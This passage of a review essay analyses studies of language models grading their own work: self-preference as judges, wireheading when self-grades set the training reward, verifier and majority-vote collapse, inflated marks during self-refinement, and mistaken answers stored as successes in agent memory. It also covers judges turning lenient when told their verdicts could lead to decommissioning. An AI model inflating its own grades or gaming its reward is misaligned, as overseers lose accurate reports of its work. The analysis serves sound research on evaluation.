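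Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models prefer their own answers mostly because those answers are better, and that models that are better at a task are also better at judging it. They found correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 between a model's accuracy at a task and its accuracy as a judge. But in the example above, a judge that always picked its own answer, without reading either, would be right in 90 of 100 pairs and have a deserved share of 90%. A model can therefore score high on these measures because it is good at the task, even if it has little skill at judging. The harmful rate doesn't have this weakness, but it doesn't measure how the judge would treat another model's wrong answer.

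### Allowing for poor judgement

A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. It will then often choose its own wrong answer, and might choose anyone else's wrong answer just as often. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, turned this objection into a baseline. Let s(A, B) be the probability that a judge votes for answer A over answer B. When the judge's own answer is worse than a reference model's answer, they calculate

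excess = s(own worse answer, reference answer) − s(another model's worse answer, reference answer).

The question and the reference answer stay the same, and only the writer of the worse answer changes. A judge that flips a coin scores 0.5 on both terms, so its excess is zero. Earlier methods would have counted a harmful rate of 50%.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline to reproductions of four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. Across 37,448 pairs, only 10.4% of the self-preference that the earlier methods would have reported exceeded the baseline. In about half the experiments the excess was not statistically significant, and in 44% it was zero or negative.

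The average conceals large differences. The table shows how often selected judges voted for the worse answer, with the middle column obtained by subtraction:

| Judge and task | Own worse answer (%) | Another model's worse answer (%) | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.9 | 37.6 | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0 | 42.7 | 19.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, open-ended instructions | 43.5 | 20.6 | 22.9 |
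| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail summaries | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 |
| GPT-4, XSum summaries | 47.2 | 70.0 | −22.8 |

Some judges clearly still show self-preference. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the excess on MMLU grew steadily with size, from 2.8 points for the smallest judge to 19.3 for the largest. This supports the earlier finding that larger models show more harmful self-preference. However, strong models leave few mistakes to study, and Qwen2.5-72B had only 50 on MMLU and 20 on MATH500.

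If an unclear standard leaves more room for self-preference, the excess over the baseline should be larger on open-ended tasks. The evidence for this is mixed. The baseline accounted for 99% of the measured self-preference on MATH500, but 83% on translation, 79% on open-ended instructions and 68% on truthfulness. However, MMLU, which has an answer key, had some of the largest excesses, and the summaries had none. The tasks also differ in their judges and in how the researchers decided which answer was worse, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of a clear standard.

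The baseline also changes the case for asking judges to reason before they decide. Chen and colleagues found that written reasoning cut the harmful rate of Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 from 57% to 19%. Roytburg and colleagues found that, with reasoning, the same model's excess rose from 9.4 to 18.9 points on MATH500 but fell from 10.3 to −4.8 points on MMLU. Reasoning may help a judge spot mistakes in general without removing its extra preference for its own.

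### Summaries without an answer key

The negative figures for GPT-4, and similar ones for GPT-3.5, seem to contradict the original finding on summaries. Both models voted for other models' worse summaries about 20 points more often than for their own. But "worse" means something different here than in mathematics, because no program can check which of two summaries is better. Roytburg and colleagues had GPT-5 decide, using a prompt they had first checked against a small set of human judgements. A summary that GPT-5 placed second could still be better for a reader with other priorities.

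The matching is also looser for summaries. On tasks with answer keys, Roytburg and colleagues checked their results by matching wrong answers that gave the same letter, but two summaries that lose to the same reference may lose by very different margins. The comparison summaries for GPT-4 came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B and may have been better than GPT-4's, which would justify GPT-4's voting for them more often. GPT-5's preferences could also have contributed. If they resemble GPT-4's, GPT-4's summaries would have lost only when they were clearly poor.

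The negative excess is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 is biased against itself. But it shows that a model's preference for its own summaries can disappear when the comparison changes, so the original result is an unreliable basis for estimating how much a model inflates its own grades.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, measured self-preference in marks instead of choices. Their test has 150 documents of six kinds, from news to medical papers and booking conversations, in English and Chinese. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B both wrote summaries and marked them on three percentages:

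- faithfulness, the share of a summary's sentences that contain no factual error;
- completeness, the share of the document's key facts that the summary includes;
- conciseness, the share of the summary's sentences that contain a key fact.

The overall score is the average of the three. Min and colleagues took the score each model gave its own summaries and subtracted the average score the other models gave them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored its own summaries higher than the other models did, but Llama-3.1-70B scored its own lower.

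The scoring scheme may be part of the reason. Its fixed weights prevent a grader from giving fluency a weight of 0.9 when fluency is the summary's main strength, much as fixed criteria limited the students in 1989. Graders still have to decide doubtful cases, such as whether a vague sentence conveys a key fact. GPT-4o proposed the key facts, and it voted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B on which to keep, so the standard may reflect the preferences of three of the four models that later applied it. Min and colleagues did not compare results with and without fixed weights, so the effect of fixing them remains unknown.

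As with Alexander's models, general severity or leniency could also explain these differences. The comparison uses the other models' marks as its standard, although human annotators had scored the same summaries. The annotators' scores for English averaged 74.1 across the three percentages for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries and 68.0 for Llama-3.1-70B's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's higher self-grades could therefore be closer to the human scores than the other models' marks were. Subtracting the human score from each self-grade would measure inflation directly, for readers who accept those key facts and equal weights.

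Chen and colleagues argue that their findings should extend to subjective tasks because the likely causes of self-preference, including a model's familiarity with its own style, don't depend on whether a task has an answer key. They add that many subjective tasks contain parts that can be checked. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that the 86% harmful rate, or the 10.4% that remains after applying the baseline, holds for summaries.

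A better test would use factual errors, which can be checked against the article. An experimenter could pair summaries that cover the same facts, where only one contradicts the article, and see whether a judge excuses the contradiction more often in its own summary than in another model's. This would measure undeserved preference involving factual errors, but not preference over which facts to include. Suppose one summary mentions the cost of a bridge and another mentions the closure of a ferry. If a model prefers its own summary because it mentions the cost, no one can tell from the article whether the preference is deserved.

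## What happens when a model is trained on its own grades

A model's high grade for its own work does more harm when it is also the training reward, because training then reinforces the behaviour that produced it. Africa and Ting trained two small language models on their own grades and compared them with copies whose grades had no effect on the reward. They give a proof that a model earns more reward by giving itself the top grade than by working honestly, and they report an experiment in which models came to do this. They also argue that ambiguous tasks make the problem worse, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

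### Wireheading

Wireheading means manipulating how a reward is measured instead of doing the task the reward is meant to encourage. The term goes back to experiments that Olds and Milner published in 1954, in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains compulsively stimulated themselves instead of pursuing natural rewards such as food.

Africa and Ting treat wireheading as one kind of reward hacking, which is the exploitation of any flaw in a reward. They distinguish it from other kinds because it needs a different remedy. Designers can deal with most reward hacking by specifying the reward more carefully, but if the agent controls the measurement, they have to take that control away.

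The boundary isn't always sharp. One of the paper's examples of ordinary reward hacking is a robot hand that moved between a camera and an object so that it seemed to have grasped the object, which also looks like interference with a measurement. A model that writes "1.0" in a space its designers provided for a grade has not broken into anything, so one could equally say that the designers chose a bad reward. Either way, the remedy is to stop using the self-grade to set the reward.

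### Why the top grade always pays

The proof uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of an agent that acts repeatedly without seeing the full state of the world. In each round the agent takes an action and receives an observation. The intended reward depends on the true state, but the implemented reward, which training increases, depends only on the observation. A wireheading action affects the observation directly, while a task-focused action can affect it only by changing the world.

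A model that grades itself outputs a pair (y, g), where y is the text and g is its grade from 0 to 1. The reward is meant to be the quality of y, but the implemented reward is g, so a page of nonsense graded 1 earns more than an excellent summary graded 0.8.

The lemma rests on three assumptions:

- Some action earns the maximum reward of 1 whatever the state of the world.
- That action is available in every round.
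- Task-focused actions earn at most r_task on average, where r_task is below 1.

Rewards in later rounds count for less, by a factor γ (at least 0 and below 1) for each round of delay. An agent that takes the top grade every time earns

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

and no agent can do better. An agent that works honestly for one round and then does as well as possible earns at most

r_task + γ/(1 − γ).

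The first expression exceeds the second by 1 − r_task, so the top grade beats honest work by at least that much. With γ = 0.9 and r_task = 0.6, the totals are 10 and 9.6. Working honestly in every round would give a total of only 6.

The proof shows which behaviour earns the most reward, but it doesn't show that training will produce that behaviour. The lemma predicts inflated grades but not worse summaries, since a good summary and a bad one earn the same reward if both get a grade of 1.

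The third assumption can fail on easy tasks. If a model always gets its sums right, an honest grade is always 1, so the model gains nothing by inflating it.

### The experiment

Africa and Ting used Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta, and Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral AI. The models performed three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising CNN/DailyMail articles in one sentence. An external score, called accuracy in the paper, recorded whether the first two kinds of answer were right. For the summaries it was a ROUGE score. The experiment had three conditions:

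| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External score |
| Honest | Yes | External score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | Self-grade |

"Honest" is the name of a condition, not a description of the model's character. The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so comparing them isolates the effect of letting the model's own grade determine its reward.

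Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, so each example came up five times. Training used REINFORCE, which makes each output more or less likely according to how far its reward is above or below a running average of earlier rewards. Each update applied to both the answer and the grade, so under Selfgrade, a poor summary that happened to receive a high grade became more likely, and so did the high grade.

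This method also has a stopping point. Once a model gives itself a grade of 1 every time, the running average climbs to 1, and the difference between the grade and the average disappears. If the average keeps nine-tenths of its old value each round, a difference of 0.4 shrinks below 0.04 in 22 rounds. After that, the model's summaries could get better or worse without affecting its training.

### How much the grades rose

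Two versions of the paper report different effect sizes. One reports inflation of 0.41 on summaries under Selfgrade and between −0.02 and 0.03 in the Honest condition, and concludes that self-grading is safe when it doesn't control the reward. The other reports inflation under Selfgrade of about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on sentiment, and about 0.55 on summaries in the Honest condition. In that version's abstract, Africa and Ting warn that models may still be overconfident, to a lesser but significant degree, when their grades don't affect the reward.

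The larger figures fit the other evidence better. In the version with the lower figures, accuracy levels off at around 0.5 on Llama's summaries, but the plotted scores are about 0.05 under Selfgrade and 0.20 under Control. A ROUGE score of 0.5 would also be surprisingly high for a single sentence, since BRIO, a system trained on references of this kind, scored 0.385 on CNN articles.

In both versions, Selfgrade inflated grades more than the Honest condition did. The difference between 0.92 and 0.55 comes from worse summaries as well as higher grades. If the Honest model's summaries scored about 0.20, as the Control model's did, its average grade was about 0.75. The Selfgrade model's summaries scored 0.05, so its average grade would have been 0.97. Of the 0.37 difference in inflation, 0.22 would then come from higher grades and 0.15 from worse summaries.

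The summaries may have become worse because the Selfgrade model lost the external score, rather than because it gained control of its reward. In the Honest condition, training on the ROUGE score still pushed the model to write something like the references, but nothing did so under Selfgrade. Training another copy on random rewards would show how much summaries deteriorate when the reward doesn't depend on them.

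Grade inflation doesn't always ruin a model's answers. Mistral-7B reached an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic under Selfgrade while inflating its grades, possibly because its early grades were partly sound. If right answers received 0.9 and wrong ones 0.6 in the first rounds, training would favour right answers until every answer received the top grade.

### The ceiling and the scale

A grade can't exceed 1. Once a model always gives itself that grade, its inflation is

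1 − average accuracy,

and depends on nothing else. At Mistral's accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic, inflation can't exceed 0.25. With summaries scoring 0.05, it can reach 0.95. Even if the Selfgrade model's summaries had stayed as good as the Control model's, the top grade would have produced an inflation of 0.80. A task with low scores must therefore show more inflation than a task with high ones, whether or not its standard is ambiguous.

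Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, states the same limit for models trained on their own judgements of whether an answer is correct. The gap between the share of answers the judge accepts and the share that are correct is

(1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers accepted) − accuracy × (share of right answers rejected),

which can't be more than 1 − accuracy. Zhou tested this on school mathematics problems, where every answer is a number that a program can check. Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote several answers to each problem without its usual reasoning and judged them itself. Training then made the accepted answers more likely than the rejected ones. Before training, the model accepted 65.1% of its wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of its right ones. With an accuracy of 0.209, that gives a gap of 0.507. After training the gap was 0.735, while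 accuracy had barely changed.

So a very large gap can arise on a task with no ambiguity if the model is usually wrong. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, on a related set of problems, its accuracy before training was 0.836 and the gap after training was only 0.086. A more accurate model has less room for a gap, which explains much of this fall but not all of it. The gap was 93% of the largest possible without reasoning and about half with it, although the second figure comes from a single run.

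Zhou's models also inflated their scores in a different way. They couldn't write down the reward themselves, so training changed their answers, making the wrong ones more convincing to the judge. When Zhou kept the original judge fixed and showed it wrong answers from before and after one round of training, the share it accepted rose from 0.65 to 0.89.

A ROUGE score of 0.2 doesn't mean that a summary is 20% correct. The Honest model's average grade of about 0.75 might be reasonable for a competent one-sentence summary, so an inflation of 0.55 doesn't by itself show that the model was overconfident.

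Summary length adds to the problem. Suppose a reference has 50 words and a 20-word summary uses only words from it. Precision is 1 and recall is 0.4, so the usual ROUGE-1 score is 0.57. A reader who thought this was the best possible one-sentence summary of the article and gave it 1 would appear to inflate the grade by 0.43.

The scale doesn't explain the whole result. ROUGE was the standard in every condition, and the Selfgrade model's summaries scored a quarter of what the Control model's did, while its own grades approached 1. A gap that large is hard to attribute to wording alone, though human ratings of the summaries would show how much quality was lost.

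### Does ambiguity make inflation worse?

In the version with the lower figures, Africa and Ting report that inflation was two to three times as high on summaries as on arithmetic. They describe this as consistent with their theory that ambiguous tasks amplify wireheading. But the lemma has no term for ambiguity. The gain from taking the top grade is 1 − r_task, which depends on how high an honest grade could be.

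Ambiguity might even reduce the gain from inflating grades. If any grade from 0.6 to 0.9 were defensible for a summary, a model that always chose 0.9 would stay within the standard, and giving itself the top grade of 1 would add only 0.1. On arithmetic, a model that was right 60% of the time and marked itself accurately would average 0.6, and could gain 0.4 by marking every answer correct.

The hypothesis is still plausible if it is about learning instead of the final reward. Training can strengthen only those grades that a model sometimes gives. With an unclear standard, a model may often give itself the top grade from the start, whereas it may seldom give that grade to a sum it can recognise as wrong. Consider a model that chooses between grades of 1 and 0.5, and gives the top grade with probability p. The average push towards the top grade in each round is proportional to

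0.5 × p × (1 − p).

This is 0.125 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.02, so inflation would begin roughly 13 times faster in the first case. Both models could still end up giving themselves 1 every time. If ambiguity works this way, it would affect how soon grades rise, and comparing final levels of inflation would miss that effect.

Testing the idea requires keeping the task and its difficulty the same while changing the grading standard. An experimenter could write five yes-or-no questions for each article, such as whether the council approved the bridge, and score every summary by the share of them it answers. All the models would write their summaries from the same prompt. When grading, one group would see the five questions and be told to report the share answered, while the other would be told only to judge how well the summary captured what mattered. If the questions differed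 from article to article, the first group couldn't easily learn them in advance.

The experimenter could then freeze the summaries and train only the grading step, with the self-grade as the reward. Both groups would have the same average score, and so the same ceiling. If grades rose sooner with the vague instruction, ambiguity would be the likely cause. The second group's starting grades might be on a different scale from the score, so the experimenter would learn more from the rise in grades during training than from the inflation at any one moment. Training a copy of each group with a reward that didn't depend on its grades would show how much the grades drift anyway.

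The closest existing evidence comes from judges that receive no training. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that replacing a basic prompt with a long, detailed one cut the judges' leniency rate from 81.3% to 52.4%, so clearer instructions can make judges stricter, at least on that study's classification task. But the judges were marking other models' answers and were not rewarded for giving high marks. On ambiguous items, two judges that differed only in the underlying model disagreed 36.5% of the time, so an experiment on ambiguity would need more than one or two models.

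### Training a model to grade accurately

Separating the grade from the reward removes the incentive to inflate it, but it doesn't teach a model to grade well. Suppose a model in the Honest condition writes a summary with a ROUGE score of 0.2 when the running average is 0.15. The reward is 0.05 above average whether the model gives the summary 0.9 or 0.3. Training strengthens whichever grade the model happened to choose. If it chooses 0.9 with probability p, the average push towards that grade is proportional to

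p × (1 − p) − (1 − p) × p = 0.

The grade can still change, by chance or because the same model weights produce both the summary and the grade, but nothing pushes it towards the score. So the overconfidence in the Honest condition, if real, is unsurprising.

A penalty on the squared difference between the grade and the score would give the model a reason to grade accurately. With q as the external score, the reward becomes

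q − (g − q)².

A summary that scores 0.2 earns 0.2 with a grade of 0.2, but −0.44 with a grade of 1.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, applied this idea to questions with right and wrong answers. A model states an answer and its confidence, c, that the answer is correct. The score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the average reward works out at

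p² − (c − p)².

The model gets the highest reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating a confidence equal to the probability that it is correct. The penalty therefore gives the model no incentive to choose a bad answer just because it can predict that the answer will fail.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. They compared this reward with one for correctness alone. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% with the penalty and 63.0% without it. They also grouped answers with similar stated confidence and measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The average gap was 0.03 with the penalty and 0.37 without it.

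The second figure, 0.37, equals the share of questions that the model trained only for correctness got wrong. Its average squared error was also 0.37. A model would produce both numbers by claiming near certainty every time. This model's stated confidence was about as high as it could go, even though it never affected the reward. Stating confidence is a different task from self-grading, and the model had to do it only after training had ended. But the result shows that inflation can be extreme even when a model has no control over its reward.

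On tasks outside its training, the model that Damani and colleagues trained with the penalty had an average gap of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained only for correctness. Accurate confidence on one kind of question carried over only partly to others.

For summaries, the penalty can make training favour one that nobody likes much over one that divides readers but has a higher average mark. The proof for right and wrong answers doesn't cover this side effect. Suppose q is the mark of one reader chosen at random. Every reader gives summary A 0.5, while half give summary B 0.9 and half give it 0.2. B's average mark is 0.55, which is also the best possible grade for it. That grade is always 0.35 away from the reader's mark, so the penalty is 0.35², or 0.1225, and B's average total reward is about 0.43. A earns the full 0.5. Averaging several readers' marks before calculating the penalty,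 or giving the penalty less weight, would reduce this effect.

Calculating the penalty also still requires a value for q. If q is a ROUGE score, the model learns to forecast that score, and may correctly forecast 0.13 for a good paraphrase. If the model supplies q itself, it can avoid the penalty by setting both its forecast and q to 1.

Researchers in mathematics have looked for ways to obtain q without an answer key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a system for writing proofs, which have no single final answer to check. Its developers trained a language model to verify proofs and added a check on whether the faults it reported were real. They then rewarded the proof-writing model for proofs that the verifier scored highly. The reward is still useful only if the verifier's marks are accurate.

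Zhou found a simpler solution for problems with a numerical answer. The judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers produced by training when a prompt told it to work out the answer independently, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison. The method works only if the judge can solve the problem and a program can match the answer exactly. It doesn't transfer directly to summaries, because two good summaries of the same article may not match. Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit to a rubric before reading the work, but leaves that for future research.

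### Larger models and untested incentives

Africa and Ting acknowledge that they tested only two models and three tasks. Larger models might be less prone to inflating their grades, or might exploit control over their reward in subtler ways. Writing a high number is also about the simplest form of wireheading, and the experiment doesn't show how a model would behave if it had to manipulate a longer process with several tools.

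They also found that Llama-3.1-8B inflated its grades earlier and more strongly than Mistral-7B, and took this as support for the prediction that wireheading grows with scale. The support is weak because the models differ by only about a billion parameters, and different companies trained them on different data. The main plot is also based on only three training runs. A better test would compare several model sizes from one family.

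Africa and Ting's final warning is that a model that can work out how people use its grades might learn to inflate them to influence a deployment decision, even if the grades don't affect its reward. They did not test this. In their experiment, the grades had no consequences beyond training, and no prompt suggested otherwise.

*Context Over Content* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. Three LLM judges assessed whether responses to harmful requests were unsafe, with and without a statement that their verdicts could lead to a model's retraining, decommissioning or deployment. The judges were more lenient with the statement in 58 of 72 comparisons. In the largest change, the share of responses that DeepSeek-R1 flagged as unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%.

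The results don't neatly fit the natural explanation that the judges were sparing the model under assessment. The researchers expected the mention of deployment to make judges stricter, since a mistake could then reach the public, but it too made them more lenient. Any mention of consequences might have had this effect. The judges were also marking other models' responses and had no training that rewarded leniency, so the study shows that a judge's marks can depend on what it is told they will be used for, but not that models learn to protect themselves.

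Even without any such awareness, grades can also affect which models are kept. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model in the Honest condition and deploys the one with the highest average self-grade. If the versions write equally good summaries, the choice favours the most generous grader. If the developer then trains ten more versions from that one and chooses in the same way, self-grades can rise again, even though they were never part of the reward.

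## Inflated self-grades in checking, revision and memory

A self-grade can change what a model does next even if the model never gives itself an overall mark. A model may check its answer against a list of requirements, revise a draft based on its own criticism, or store an answer for reuse because it judged the answer correct. If the model judges its work too generously, the mistake carries over into later outputs.

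### Checking with shared weights

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) trained a Cohere language model to follow instructions, with rewards based on checklists. For the instruction "Write exactly three bullet points about Paris. Do not use the word 'travel'", the checklist has three questions: are there exactly three bullet points, is each about Paris, and does the response avoid the word "travel"? A language model acting as verifier answers yes or no to each question, and the reward is the share of yes answers. Another model wrote the checklists before training began, so the model in training could not make the questions easier. It could change only its responses and, where it was also the verifier, the verdicts.

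The model scored 73.9% before training on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as length limits and required keywords. When the same weights both wrote and verified the responses, the score fell to 55.1% by step 400, while the measured reward rose. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse" because the verifier comes to answer yes to almost every question about almost every response.

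They give two reasons for it. A model tends to overlook the mistakes it finds easiest to make. And when writing and checking share weights, training can raise the reward by making the verifier more permissive. Let c be the share of checklist items that the responses satisfy, t the share of satisfied items that the verifier accepts, and f the share of failed items that it accepts. The average reward is

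ct + (1 − c)f.

With c = 0.7, t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, the reward is 0.72. Improving the responses so that c = 0.8 would raise it to 0.78. A verifier that accepts everything raises it to 1 even if the responses don't improve. Training then stalls, as it does once a model always gives itself the top grade.

A further experiment helps separate the two explanations. Dash and colleagues used a fixed copy of the starting model as the verifier, and after 200 steps the trained model scored 73.8%, almost exactly its starting score. The copy shared the starting model's blind spots, but training could not make it more permissive. Shared blind spots may be enough to make the checks useless, while the collapse seems to require a verifier whose weights can change. This conclusion is tentative because the runs differed in length. Larger, separate verifiers raised the score to between 82% and 84% in the same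 200 steps.

To prevent the collapse, Dash and colleagues collected several verdicts on each item instead of one and trained the model on examples with known correct verdicts. They also penalised yes verdicts on doubtful items in responses that failed the checklist overall. In some runs, they added the model's own recent responses to the verifier's training examples, keeping only items on which its repeated verdicts clearly favoured one answer.

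| Self-verification with stabilisers | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9 |
| Known verdicts, 3 votes per item, strong penalty | 74.8 |
| The same with a weaker penalty | 75.6 |
| Recent responses added, 3 votes | 76.3 |
| Recent responses added, 8 votes | 77.0 |

These runs lasted only 100 steps, so they don't show whether the stabilisers would still work at step 400. The method also needs known verdicts from an outside source.

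### Checking by majority vote

A model can also check itself by answering a question many times and treating its most common answer as correct. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on mathematics problems this way, with a reward of 1 for each answer that matched the majority. At first the model did as well as one trained on the right answers, but later its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Even the most stable settings tested collapsed by about 1,000 training steps.

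*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes one majority-vote run from that work. The share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, even as the reward itself went up.

A small example shows how both can happen. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, and a model answers ten times. Three answers are 15, one is 12, and the other six are all different and wrong. Majority voting gives each 15 a reward of 1 and every other answer a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.3, and six of the ten rewards are correct, because only the 15s and the 12 are graded wrongly. Training makes 15 more likely. Once all ten answers are 15, the average reward is 1 and none of the rewards is correct.

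Correctness doesn't enter into the training rule. If p is the probability of the majority answer, a full update changes it to

wp / (wp + 1 − p),

where w is a number above 1 that depends on the training settings. With w = 2 and p = 0.4, three updates give 0.57, 0.73 and 0.84. Actual training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction. It helps if the model's favourite answer is usually right. Gupta and Joshi cite a run on a small set of problems in which majority voting raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 12.9% to 40.2%.

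Rewarding a model for confidence can fail in other ways. Researchers in the Qwen3-1.7B study also rewarded the model for assigning a high probability to its whole answer. This probability is calculated by multiplying together a number below 1 for each word or part of a word, so shorter answers tend to score higher, and the model's answers became too brief. Rewards for low average uncertainty led the model to repeat itself, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

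### Revising an essay for the same model

Self-grades can become inflated without any training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revise 23 personal essays from college applications. One copy of a model acted as the judge and another as the author. The judge gave advice and marks out of ten, using a rubric that covered grammar, depth, detail and style. The author then rewrote the essay and the judge marked the new version, and this continued for five rounds. Only the text in the model's prompt changed between rounds.

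Pan and colleagues recruited 23 annotators with a background in the humanities to mark the essays against the same rubric. Three annotators marked each essay, and no annotator saw two versions of the same essay. Their marks served as a reference and were never passed to the author or the judge. As a further comparison, the same language model marked each version without access to the earlier rounds.

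As the judge, GPT-3.5 gave the original essays about the same marks as the annotators. Its marks then rose and levelled off, while the annotators' marks fell in the last round. When GPT-3.5 marked each version separately, its marks stayed close to the annotators'. So the inflation came from the revision process, not simply from using a language model as a judge. Marking the final draft in a fresh conversation might remove much of it.

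Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds each role could see:

| | Judge sees one round | Judge sees three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Author sees one round | Clear gap between judge and annotators | No statistically significant gap |
| Author sees three rounds | No statistically significant gap | Larger gap |

When the judge saw three rounds and the author saw only one, the judge's marks were not significantly inflated. The judge could still see the author following its advice, so seeing this does not seem enough to inflate the marks. Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of a model given the same history come to misread the rubric in the same way. There were only 23 essays in each setting, though, so some inflation may have gone undetected where the gap was not significant.

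The judge and the annotators agreed closely only on grammar, where both saw steady improvement. On the other criteria, the annotators' marks levelled off after one revision or later fell. This fits the idea that vague criteria allow more inflation, since grammar has relatively firm rules. It could also mean that GPT-3.5 was better at correcting grammar than at adding depth.

One sample run shows the judge rewarding explicit explanation. The student's essay about leading a speaking team ended with a joke: "Oh, and did I mention that we got into the top 3?" By the second revision, the author had added two sentences after the joke to explain the lesson about trust and collaboration. The judge raised the essay's mark for depth from 7 to 9, although some readers might prefer it without the explanation. In the next round, the author returned the same text, and the judge lowered depth to 8 and detail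 from 9 to 7. A change of a point or two in one run may therefore be noise, so the averages matter more.

GPT-4's marks were also too high, but by less, and the annotators saw improvement in its later drafts. So stronger models may be less prone to the problem, but two models are too few to establish a trend, and both are now old.

Later work also casts doubt on revision without outside help. *FinLFQA* (2025), a test of long answers to financial questions, found that every model it tested did worse after revising with its own feedback than when it answered once. Feedback from a much larger model helped a model with three billion parameters but not one with one billion, so the model doing the revising also has to be able to use good feedback.

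A model that stops revising has in effect accepted its own answer. In *RefineBench* (2025), most models stopped after about three or four rounds, although even the best score was below 32%. Longer reasoning improved the answers of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not make additional rounds of revision much more useful. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that nearly all the new systems it covers base their criticism on an outside source, such as program output or retrieved evidence. It adds that revision without such a source still helps somewhat with explicit requirements that a model can recheck, but helps less with open-ended reasoning.

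Revising a prompt can inflate grades, just as revising an answer can. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a program that rewrote another model's instructions found that the judge gave higher scores to explanations containing certain keywords. It then added an instruction to begin every explanation with a stock passage full of those keywords, which raised the score without adding meaning. The judge had matched human labels 80% of the time on the small set used to adjust it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set.

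### Storing mistakes in memory

An agent (a language model that carries out tasks in several steps) can learn from experience without changing its weights. It stores each question with its answer and a grade, then retrieves similar cases when a new question arrives. Suppose it writes a database query that wrongly counts cancelled orders as sales, and marks the query correct. When someone next asks about sales, the agent may retrieve that query, copy the mistake and store the result as another success.

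Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, call this the Echo Gap. Write r for the stored grade and U for the true value of the answer, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The error in the grade is

b = r − U.

The Echo Gap has two conditions, both about wrong answers only. First, the average of b must be above zero, meaning that the agent overrates its mistakes on average. Second, b must rise with the number of times the agent reuses an answer, so that the most overrated mistakes have the most influence. An agent that retrieves its highest-graded memories first will tend to meet the second condition. An agent that retrieves memories by similarity alone can still give more weight to those marked correct, and Asadolahi and colleagues count this as influence too.

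On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 31% of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4 accepted 41% and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini accepted 54%. All three models have the problem, but these figures can't be used to rank them because the researchers did not establish the right answers in the same way for each.

It is harder to show that the errors build on themselves. Asadolahi and colleagues examined this with an agent that answers questions by writing database queries. It failed on 32% of questions when none of the retrieved memories was a wrong answer marked correct, and on 61% when all of them were. Its grader accepted 76% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones. With a failure rate of 32%, the share of accepted memories that are wrong would be

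(0.32 × 0.76) / (0.32 × 0.76 + 0.68 × 0.90) = 0.28.

Those wrong memories cause more failures, which add more wrong memories. By this calculation, the share eventually settles at 0.45. The observed share was 0.42, which Asadolahi and colleagues take as evidence that the errors compound.

The researchers' own results suggest a simpler explanation. The same agent with no memory failed on 47.6% of the questions. Putting 0.476 into the formula instead of 0.32 gives 0.43, with no feedback from memory. The 32% figure may be low partly because questions that retrieve good memories are easier, although the researchers found a similar pattern among simple, moderate and challenging questions. Wrong memories may well do harm, but the match between 0.45 and 0.42 doesn't show that errors compounded.

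### When a second grader helps

Asadolahi and colleagues argue that having another model check the stored grades works only if that model meets what they call the error-independence condition. Its grades must track the truth, and its errors must be independent of the errors in the self-grades.

Suppose an agent has stored ten answers, of which 1 to 6 are right and 7 to 10 are wrong. A second grader can only withdraw approval from answers that the agent has accepted:

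| | Answers accepted | Correct verdicts | Trusted after the check | Wrong share of trusted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-grade | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8 | 6 of 10 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8 | 1/3 |
| Grader X | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 8 of 10 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8 | 1/3 |
| Grader Y | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 10 | 7 of 10 | 2, 3, 4 | 0 |

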